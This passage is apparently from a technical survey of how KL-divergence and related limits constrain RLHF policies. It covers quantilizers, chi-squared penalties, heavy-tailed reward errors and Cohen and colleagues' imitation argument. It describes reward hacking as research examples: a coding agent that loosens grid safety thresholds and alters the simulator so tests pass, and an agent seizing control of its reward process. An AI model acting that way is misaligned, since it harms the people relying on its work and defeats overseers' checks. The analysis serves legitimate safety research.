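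The proof counts the tokens that change but ignores how much each change adds to the KL divergence. Suppose the reference model reasons its way to 7 half the time and to 5 the other half, and then states the number it reached in 99.9% of cases. A policy can always answer 7 by always reasoning toward 7, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it keeps the old reasoning and overrides the answer whenever it has reached 5, the divergence is about 3.5 nats. The exact optimum of the penalized objective uses the lower-divergence method because it reweights whole responses. The proof is more convincing when the answer depends only loosely on the reasoning, as when a model is guessing. The experiments also used a weak penalty, with β = 0.005, so they don't show what a stronger one would do.

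The average KL divergence per token can be small even when a model's answers change a lot. If the reference model would give a certain answer one time in ten, whatever reasoning comes before it, always giving that answer adds 2.3 nats of KL divergence. Over a 1,000-token response, this averages 0.0023 nats per token, which looks like almost no change. Reporting the divergence by token position would reveal the change.

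### Capping the probability ratio

A stricter limit prevents the policy from making any response more than C times as probable as it was under the reference model. With a cap of 10, a one-in-a-million behavior can reach a probability of at most 0.001%. This cap also keeps the KL divergence from the reference model within ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, but a KL budget of 2.3 nats alone would let the same behavior reach 20%.

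Jessica Taylor proposed a method with this property, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution by a score and picks at random from the top fraction. Picking from the top tenth guarantees an expected cost of at most 10 times the base distribution's, and picking from the top hundredth at most 100 times, according to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked.

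The proof takes one line. Each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as probable, and every other action drops to zero. For any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,c(y) \le 10 \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,c(y).$$

The guarantee doesn't require knowing which actions are costly or whether the costs have heavy tails, as long as the average cost under the base distribution is finite. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. This is because, if no action's probability can increase more than tenfold, the expected score is highest when the probabilities of the top-scoring actions are multiplied by 10 until they add up to 1.

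Best-of-n sampling from the reference model automatically satisfies a ratio cap. A response can win only if it is among the n draws, so its probability rises by a factor of at most n. With n = 16, a one-in-a-million behavior stays below 16 in a million. The KL formula for best-of-16 gives 1.8 nats, and a validator who knew only that figure would have to allow for the behavior occurring up to 17% of the time. So for best-of-n, the number of samples is a much better safety figure than the number of nats.

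A developer can enforce a cap on a trained policy while it is in use. For each response, the system divides the probability under the policy by the probability under the reference model. If this ratio exceeds the cap, C, the system keeps the response with probability C divided by the ratio, and otherwise replaces it with a fresh response from the reference model. No response is then more than C + 1 times as probable as under the reference model. But a policy 8 nats from its reference model, like the target in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, typically gives responses that are about 3,000 times as probable. With a cap of 10, the system would replace nearly all of these responses and lose most of what the policy had learned.

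The cap must also apply to whole responses. A sequence of 20 actions, each with a reference probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million. If a cap lets each action double in probability, the whole sequence can become certain. PPO limits probability ratios for single tokens, so it doesn't guarantee a limit for whole responses. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do poorly, and notes that the method depends heavily on the choice of base distribution.

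### Penalizing the ratio itself

The chi-squared divergence is a compromise between a KL budget and a ratio cap. It averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

Raising a behavior's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred brings the chi-squared divergence to about 100, because 1% of the policy's responses are now 10,000 times as likely as under the reference model.

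This divergence also limits averages. The change in the average of $X$ is the sum of $(X(y)-\mu)(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over all responses. If we multiply the first factor by $\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ and divide the second by it, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X] - \mu\right| \le \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

Here σ is the ordinary standard deviation, and the tail can have any shape as long as σ is finite. For a behavior with reference probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the formula gives the maximum frequency directly. The table compares all three limits for the one-in-a-million behavior. In each row, the chi-squared limit and the ratio cap are the loosest that still keep the policy within the stated number of nats.

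| KL divergence at most (nats) | KL budget | Chi-squared limit | Ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.13% | 0.00027% |
| 10 | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |

Huang, Zhan and colleagues built a training method on this idea in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). The method changes one line of DPO by adding the probability ratio to its log, which amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If true reward ranges over R points, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as probable as under the reference policy. With the combined penalty, the limit is about $1 + R/\beta$. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

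One of their examples shows why this matters when data are scarce. Half the time, the reference model gives a safe response worth half a point. It also has two rare responses, one worth 1 point and one worth nothing, each with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of human comparisons. Otherwise, it gives another worthless response. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the comparisons, and the reward model may then confuse the two.

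With n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, a policy trained with a KL penalty on the confused reward model gives the worthless rare response half the time. With the combined penalty at the same β, it gives that response about 0.4% of the time and the safe one 99%. As β increases, the KL-penalized policy's share of safe responses peaks at 94%, because a stronger penalty also pulls the policy back toward the reference model's ordinary worthless response.

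Huang and colleagues prove that their method's shortfall against any other policy shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and that it depends on how well the reference model's responses cover that policy. Since the reference model covers itself perfectly, enough data ensures that the trained policy is not much worse than the reference model. The proof assumes that:

- the comparisons use responses from the reference model;
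- people's choices follow the standard formula linking score gaps to preferences;
- the model being trained can represent the optimal policy;
- the reward differences implied by the candidate policies stay within a fixed range.

"True reward" in this proof means whatever score explains the labelers' choices. If labelers prefer padded answers, padding is part of the true reward, and more comparisons will teach the policy to pad. The proof therefore covers errors from too little data but not errors the labelers share. The bound also contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 if true reward ranges over 5 points, so a validator can't get a useful numerical margin from the bound. The best β also depends on unknown quantities, and the researchers say it is unclear how to choose it from data.

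The experiments tested the method on summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged how often the summaries beat a baseline, and each figure is an average of three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | Combined penalty, win rate | DPO, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
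| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At its best setting, DPO did about as well as the new method. The new method did better when training went on too long or the penalty was too weak, mistakes that a safety limit should tolerate. Even so, it lost 8 points between two and four passes at β = 0.05. Its policies also stayed much closer to the reference model at the same β, so some of its advantage may come from moving less.

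### Limiting the situations a policy reaches

For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, limiting its responses limits everything it does. But an agent acts repeatedly, so small changes to its actions can lead it into situations the reference policy rarely reached. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore proposes limiting the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions of situations and actions, with later steps counting for less.

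They prove that no penalty on actions alone, averaged over steps, can guarantee that a higher penalized score means a higher true reward. Their counterexample includes a good state that the reference policy has a small probability of leaving at each step for a bad state, where it then remains. If that probability is 1%, a policy that leaves with probability 2% diverges from the reference by only 0.004 nats per step in the good state. But the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from a half to about two-thirds. The divergence is small partly because it is averaged over steps. The policy stays in the good state for 50 steps on average, and the total divergence over those steps is about 0.2 nats.

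Their positive result uses the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward over what the reference policy encounters. If ρ is positive and the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does, then

$$\frac{\text{gain in true reward}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The last term is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound given above, applied to the part of the proxy that true reward does not explain. A validator can estimate ρ by having people rate a sample of the reference model's own responses, which is far easier than estimating the angle in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. The theorem correctly gives no guarantee in the answer-length example, where the correlation is −1.

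Suppose ρ is 0.9, proxy reward is normally distributed, and a KL penalty has let the policy move 1 nat. Proxy reward has risen by 1.41 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees a rise of 0.35 in true reward. Beyond about 1.4 nats it guarantees no rise, because the chi-squared divergence grows exponentially with the KL divergence while the proxy gain grows only with its square root. If the validator could assume that the unexplained part of the proxy is also normally distributed, the KL bound would guarantee a rise of 0.89 at 1 nat, and the guaranteed rise would keep growing with the budget. The chi-squared guarantee is weaker because it rests on much weaker assumptions about the tail. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a policy could improve both rewards but their guarantee never rises above zero.

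They tested the limits in several simulations and on a chatbot. In the glucose simulation, a policy gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the proxy reward overweights the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

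| Training method | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic control | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL on situations and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | same as on actions |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | same as on actions |

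In the glucose simulation, almost all of the improvement came from limiting situations as well as actions, and the choice between KL and chi-squared made little difference. The chi-squared penalty's lead on the chatbot was also small, at 0.13 points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. The researchers chose each penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer could not observe, so these figures show what the methods can achieve with ideal tuning.

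Limiting situations also takes more work, because nobody can compute their probabilities directly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two policies' experiences apart and estimate the probability ratios from its output. This requires new samples from both policies throughout training. To keep training stable, they clip the discriminator's contribution to the reward and discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating the chi-squared divergence. A behavior that has risen from one in a million to one in two hundred would fall entirely within the discarded values, so the estimate would omit its contribution of about 25 to the true divergence.

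## Why do heavy-tailed reward errors defeat a KL limit?

A KL budget restricts the average reward error only if very large errors are rare enough. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every $a > 0$, the chance of an error above $t$ exceeds $e^{-at}$ once $t$ is large enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors, for any KL budget above zero and any target, however large, some policy within the budget has an average error above the target. Tightening the budget, even to a thousandth of a nat, therefore does not make Premise 2 true.

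### The construction in numbers

Suppose reward error is always at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$. The average error is then 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so typical errors are small. A policy could raise the probability of an error above $t$ to $10/t$ while keeping relative probabilities the same among errors above $t$ and among those below it. Errors above $t$ average $1.5t$, so they would contribute 15 to the new average, however large $t$ is.

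| t | Reference model: errors above t | Policy: errors above t | Rise in average error | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | one in $10^{18}$ | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 |

If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a 15-point rise would require about 112 nats of KL divergence under the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ bound.

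The proof has the same steps for any heavy tail. Let $F(t)$ be the reference model's chance of an error above $t$. Raising that chance to $c/t$ increases the average error by about $c$ or more, and for large $t$ it costs at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{F(t)} \text{ nats}.$$

Whether this shrinks depends on how the logarithm compares with $t$:

| Chance of an error above t | Approximate cost | As t grows |
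|---|---|---|
| $1/t^3$ | $3c\ln t\,/\,t$ | falls to zero |
| $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$ | $c/\sqrt{t}$ | falls to zero |
| $e^{-t}$ | $c$ | stays level |
| normal, standard deviation 1 | $ct/2$ | rises |

A heavy tail is exactly one for which $\ln(1/F(t))$ eventually drops below every multiple of $t$, so the cost always falls to zero.

Limits on the probability ratio rule these policies out. With a standard deviation of 0.87, the average can rise by 15 only if the chi-squared divergence is at least 300. As $t$ increases from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the policy's KL divergence falls, but its chi-squared divergence rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million.

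### What happens to true reward

Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", but true reward need not fall. If true reward is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference model has almost the same average true reward. The developer sees a huge gain in proxy reward but gets almost no improvement in true reward. So heavy-tailed error defeats Premise 2, but the conclusion that the policy is no worse than the reference model by more than a stated margin may still hold. A developer who can justify a range for true reward can bound its fall without using the proxy, although the bound is useful only for small budgets.

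That defense fails if harm itself is heavy-tailed. Suppose a few responses are disastrous, the probability of harm above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and the reward model gives these responses ordinary scores. The same table then applies to average harm, which a policy can raise by 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats.

### From a distribution to a language model

The construction so far concerns a distribution of errors, but a language model writes text one token at a time. Kwa and colleagues apply the construction to language models by reweighting whole responses. Every response with a reward above $t$ becomes more probable by the same factor, and all other responses become less probable by a second shared factor. Since proportions within each group stay the same, the KL divergence between the reweighted and original distributions of responses equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions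 of rewards.

A policy can produce the reweighted distribution by sampling each token from that distribution's conditional probabilities given the text so far. The product of these probabilities over a full response equals the response's probability under the reweighted distribution. This works because appending a token is deterministic and the reward depends only on the finished text. The theorem does not cover agents whose actions have random consequences.

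### Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero if reward error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit.

The formula for the optimal policy shows why. It multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and since proxy reward is true reward plus error, this factor splits into one part for true reward and another for error. If the two are independent, the error part has no effect on how true reward is distributed. The policy ends up with the same true reward as if the developer had optimized true reward directly at the same β. (For this to work at every β, the tails have to shrink faster than every exponential, as normal tails do.)

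The contrast between heavy and light tails does not depend on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a developer who keeps only responses with a proxy reward above some threshold. With a light enough independent error, average true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises. With a heavy enough one, it returns to the reference model's average. For example, let true reward be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the error be the $1/t^3$ error from before:

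| Proxy threshold | Share of reference responses kept | KL divergence (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 4.5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 6.8 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 13.8 | 0.03 |

A moderate reward threshold mostly selects good responses. When the threshold is high, nearly every response that passes does so because of a huge error in its reward, and is only as good as an ordinary response.

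### Would training find these policies?

The theorems show that bad policies exist within the budget, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these are only one family of high-scoring policies and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Under a KL penalty, they think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow without limit, which might let true reward grow too. The formula for the optimal policy does not predict the outcome, because with a heavy-tailed reward its normalizing constant $Z$ is infinite at every β and no optimal policy exists.

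They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large that error is. It can raise average proxy reward by finding larger errors, but to stay within the cap it must then exploit them less often or lower the quality of its ordinary responses. Once the errors are large, lowering quality reduces proxy reward much less than exploiting errors less often, so the policy lowers quality. They expect true reward to end up near the reference model's level, though this argument rests on the toy model.

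The worked example suggests a reason for doubt, because the policies with the lowest KL divergence are also the hardest to find. A training run that samples ten million responses would draw a one-in-a-million response about ten times, but would have only a 1% chance of drawing a one-in-a-billion response. If training found responses only by chance, the policy at 1.06 nats would be a much more realistic danger than the one at 0.0003. But training can also make moderately overrated responses more common and then find worse ones that are similar to them.

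In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. To give the proxy reward a heavy tail, they raised it to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses but greatly stretches the extremes. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model.

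They also replaced the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. With orders from 2 to 10, the stronger model's score generally rose and then leveled off. But β was 1 throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence for the same policy, so some of the improvement may come from a heavier penalty.

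In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the reward unstretched and trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's scores developed a heavier upper tail and kept rising, while a separate reward model's scores rose and then fell. The policy had found extreme errors already present in the attacked model, though the setting was designed to expose them.

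### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, and Starling's were ambiguous. They then used Starling to score 16,000 short responses written by a chatbot, Llama 2 7B, and these scores also looked roughly normal. The second test matters more because a reference model almost never writes random tokens.

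Their direct search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing extreme either. Using the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1% of responses would raise average reward by less than 0.03 points. They did not search every possible sequence, and they acknowledge that a stronger search might find a more extreme one.

Later work also mostly finds that rewards are light-tailed. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tail of reward scores closely follows a normal curve even where the rest of the distribution is skewed. Zhang and colleagues artificially stretched their rewards because open reward models tend to look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

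A validator should still be careful with tail estimates. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for responses from four open language models. This index is 0 for a normal tail and one third for the $1/t^3$ error. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The high values themselves were spurious, because the scores could not exceed 1 and piled up near that limit. After Zhou rescaled the scores to remove the limit, the index was close to zero or slightly negative for all four models.

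By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two tail indices takes about 1,570 observations in each tail, or roughly 31,000 responses if the tail is the top 5%. The top 5% of the 16,000 chatbot responses would contain 800, enough to distinguish a $1/t^3$ tail from a normal one over the range they cover. But Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit this kind of tail model or check whether the result changes with the cutoff.

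A tail index of 0 also doesn't rule out errors with tails heavy enough to defeat any KL budget. One example is an error whose chance of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$. And 16,000 responses provide almost no evidence about errors that occur once in a billion.

Kwa and colleagues measured proxy reward rather than its error, and they take a light-tailed proxy reward as evidence that the error is light-tailed too. They note that true reward and error could both be heavy-tailed while proxy reward is light-tailed, but consider this unusual. Yet disasters that a reward model scores as ordinary would produce exactly this pattern. Someone has to rate the responses independently to detect them.

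In *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), rewards run from 0 to 1, and a "heavy tail" means that many responses score near the maximum. A validator cannot tell from a heavy tail in this sense whether the theorems about KL budgets apply.

A language model's rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed, because a model with a maximum response length can write only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well up to large enough values. If we cap errors at 100 in the worked example, policies with almost no KL divergence can no longer raise average error much, but the one at 1.06 nats still raises it by about 10. With a normal error of the same standard deviation, the same KL divergence would allow a rise of at most 1.3.

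### Why light-tailed rewards still overoptimize

If reward models are light-tailed, and light-tailed independent errors let true reward grow indefinitely, Gao and colleagues' curves should not have turned down. Kwa and colleagues attribute this conflict mainly to the independence assumption, because policies that seek out large errors may activate features of the reward model that correlate with low true reward. Kwa and colleagues also say the reward models behind those curves may have had heavy-tailed errors. This is possible in principle, since true reward in the threshold example rises and then falls even though the error is independent of quality.

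They show that independence matters with an example that has no heavy tails. True reward is normal with standard deviation 1. For mediocre responses (true reward between −1 and 1), the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Other responses have no error. The reward model is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, but high scores come mostly from overrated mediocre responses. Average true reward falls from 0.74 among responses scoring above 1 to 0.32 among those scoring above 4.

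Kwa and colleagues give the limit for very high thresholds as 0, but it is 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need the smallest errors to reach the threshold. Their conclusion still holds, since true reward stays bounded, whereas under independence it would have grown without bound.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a similar pattern in recent reward models. They scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem and language model pairs, mostly in mathematics and programming. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more.

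If both sets of scores are normal, best-of-n then improves at first and later gets worse. With means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ for correct and wrong answers, and standard deviations $\sigma_c < \sigma_w$, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

For a gap of 1 point and standard deviations of 1 and 1.4, this gives n = 23, or about 2.2 nats of KL divergence. As n grows further, the chance of selecting a correct answer falls toward zero, even though no tail is heavy.

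Heavy-tailed errors can also do more harm when they depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had independently shown that the tail of the error decides whether optimizing a measure harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and goal are independent. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to come with low true reward, so selecting for a high proxy drives true reward to its minimum. If the error were independent, true reward would only return to its average.

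If reward errors have light tails, a KL budget can bound the average error, whether or not the error depends on quality. However, light tails do not guarantee that more optimization will keep improving true reward. Evidence of light tails therefore supports Premise 2 but does not test Premise 4.

### Clipping the reward

The simplest remedy is to bound the reward, for instance by counting every score above 10 as 10. No rare response can then add an enormous amount to the average, so the construction fails. Researchers who train agents on Atari games similarly limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. GRPO partly has this effect too, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group. In a group of eight, no response can have a normalized reward above about 2.5, however extreme its raw score. GRPO still favors the response with the extreme score, but by about the same amount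 whether that score is a hundred or a million.

The bound has to apply to each response's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that instead bounds the average reward and then subtracts a KL penalty. A policy can raise that average as far as is useful through rare responses with huge reward errors, while barely increasing the KL divergence. Every nearly optimal policy then stays close to the reference model and gains almost no true reward.

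Clipping distorts the reward when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits and losses can be extreme. Suppose one strategy earns 1 every day, while another earns 2 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses 5,000 on the remaining day. The second loses about 3 a day on average. If the developer clips daily results to between −10 and 10, the second strategy appears to earn about 1.99 a day, nearly twice as much as the first.

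A chatbot that occasionally gives disastrous advice poses the same problem. Clipping limits the proxy reward but not the harm, so the reward error remains heavy-tailed and Premise 2 remains false. Training on a clipped reward does not particularly encourage disastrous advice, but it also does very little to discourage the worst of it. A validator reviewing a clipped reward should ask how large the real loss could be.

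### Catastrophe without heavy tails

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a pessimistic conclusion while assuming that true reward lies between −1 and 1. They consider an agent that knows its environment well and picks the policy that leads to the outcomes its proxy ranks highest. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

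The developer could forbid those two actions once someone noticed them. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a proxy would need to rule out all such failures in advance. They compare two baselines. A policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or people's preferences is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. A capable agent pursuing an arbitrary objective does much worse, because it can rearrange the world to suit that objective. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $s$ between these baselines.

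Let $b$ be the average true reward from the best arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation. Let $p$ be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. To reach the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[s\log_2\frac{s}{b} + (1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-b}\right]$$

bits of information about true reward. The factor $1/p$ arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, and has to identify enough safe ones that at least one probably is. With $s = 0.5$, $b = 0.001$ and $p$ of one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits. A human comparison conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million of them.

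But four million bits is only half a megabyte, so the claim that no designer could supply enough information depends on much more extreme values. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that a safe contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. They relax this assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value, and argue that the required information may stay just as large. They leave more realistic generalization to future work. They note that a trained model with fixed parameters does not explicitly optimize an objective while in use, so the theorem may not apply to it.

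Their remedy is to limit optimization. They prove that for any amount of information above zero, some proxy and some strength of KL penalty beat the harmless baseline, provided the baseline policies are not all equally good. This works because, under a very strong penalty, the change in true reward is proportional to the covariance between proxy and true reward across the baseline policies. A proxy with even a weak positive correlation with true reward therefore helps at first, though optimizing it fully may be disastrous.

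The theorem doesn't give the penalty strength needed for a given proxy. But true reward has a fixed range here, so the KL bound for fixed-range scores still applies, and a policy within K nats of the baseline loses at most $\sqrt{2K}$ points of average true reward.

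## Is it safe to stay close to the reference model?

Every bound so far compares the trained policy with the reference model, so the bounds are only as reassuring as the reference model. Premise 3 is that the reference model and policies near it are acceptable. The usual justification is that the reference model learned by imitating people, who rarely do the things we fear. But the imitation is imperfect, and a policy can exploit its errors much as it exploits the reward model's.

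### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider a policy trained to stay near a reference model that imitates trusted people. Even if the people and the policy are both close to the reference model, the policy may not be close to the people. This is because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third.

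In their counterexample, a trusted person always calls tails on a coin flip, and a reference model that imitates this person calls heads one time in 200. The trained policy copies the reference model exactly. The person's divergence from the reference model is ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats, and the policy's is 0. But the policy's divergence from the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes calls heads and the person never does.

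A policy can stay close to the reference model and still give responses that people never write. Training a model to predict people's text minimizes the KL divergence of that text from the model, which is an average over what people write. That average hardly changes if the model also gives a little probability to things people never write. Giving one such response a probability of one in 10,000 worsens the model's predictions by only 0.0001 nats, which nobody would notice. A policy with a KL budget of 0.1 nats could then give that response 2.3% of the time.

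### An imitator that rules nothing out

Cohen and colleagues work out how much of this stray probability an ideal imitator would have. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that might be producing people's actions. A program of L bits starts with a weight proportional to $2^{-L}$, so simpler programs count for more. After each human action, the imitator multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave that action. It predicts the next action with the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

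The proof concerns an event that never happened in the training data, such as the first week in which nobody sends the agent a message.

1. Take any program that imitates people. Write a twin that behaves identically until the new event, then finds and follows a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
2. The twin is longer by some number of bits, Δ, because it needs code to recognize the event, compute the reward and search for the policy. Its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
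3. The event is not in the data, so both programs predicted all the data equally well, and the ratio of their weights has not changed.
4. When the event happens, the twins therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. The imitator gives every sequence of reward-seeking actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

The log of the probability ratio then cannot exceed Δ ln 2, so the reward-seeking policy is at most Δ ln 2 nats from the imitator. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser but still valid bound.) The bound is 21 nats if the twin needs 30 extra bits, and 693 nats if it needs 1,000.

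This total covers everything the agent does after the event, however long it runs. Most of the KL divergence accrues at the start, because once the agent has behaved like the twins for a while, their weight rises and the imitator assigns higher probability to more of the same behavior. A developer who allows an average of 10 nats per response has allowed 700 nats after 70 responses. The agent can also copy the imitator until the event, which adds no KL divergence, and save the whole budget for afterwards.

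The proof does not depend on how the people behaved, so the result holds even if they would never seek reward in this way. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with cases where nearly maximal reward is a bad sign, for example because an agent can secure it permanently only by taking control of the process that sets its reward. A limit that permits such a policy fails at its main purpose.

Total variation may be a worse measure of distance than KL divergence. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a cap on total variation, the best policy increases the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the reference model imitates people perfectly. With a cap of one percentage point, the policy could, 1% of the time, do something people never do. The cap on probability ratios described earlier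 would be stricter than a cap on KL divergence or total variation if it applied to the agent's whole sequence of actions.

### Why more data helps so slowly

In the proof, a larger sample of human behavior doesn't remove the stray probability, because the twins predict the additional data as well as the originals do. More data helps only because fewer simple events are still new, so the twin needs a longer description of the event that triggers it. In a baby's second month, almost everything is new and easy to describe, but picking out something new to an adult takes a more specific description.

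Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. Their proof uses events that consist of reaching a particular time step. For example, "step number $10^{100}$" is very short to write down but remains in the future for a very long time.

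That example also shows a weakness in the result, because no real agent will run for $10^{100}$ steps. The proposition counts every future event, however distant, but a developer only cares about those that happen while the agent is in use. The practical claim therefore rests more on experience. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

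### The silent teacher

To see whether a real language model has the same weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that had learned only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference model. After each student reply, a small sentiment model scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

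They first tried an ordinary KL penalty with a fixed β. Either the reward outweighed the penalty once the policy found a good strategy, or the penalty was so strong that the policy learned nothing. So they built a network that takes a KL budget for the whole conversation as an input and sets how much of what remains to use on each token. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

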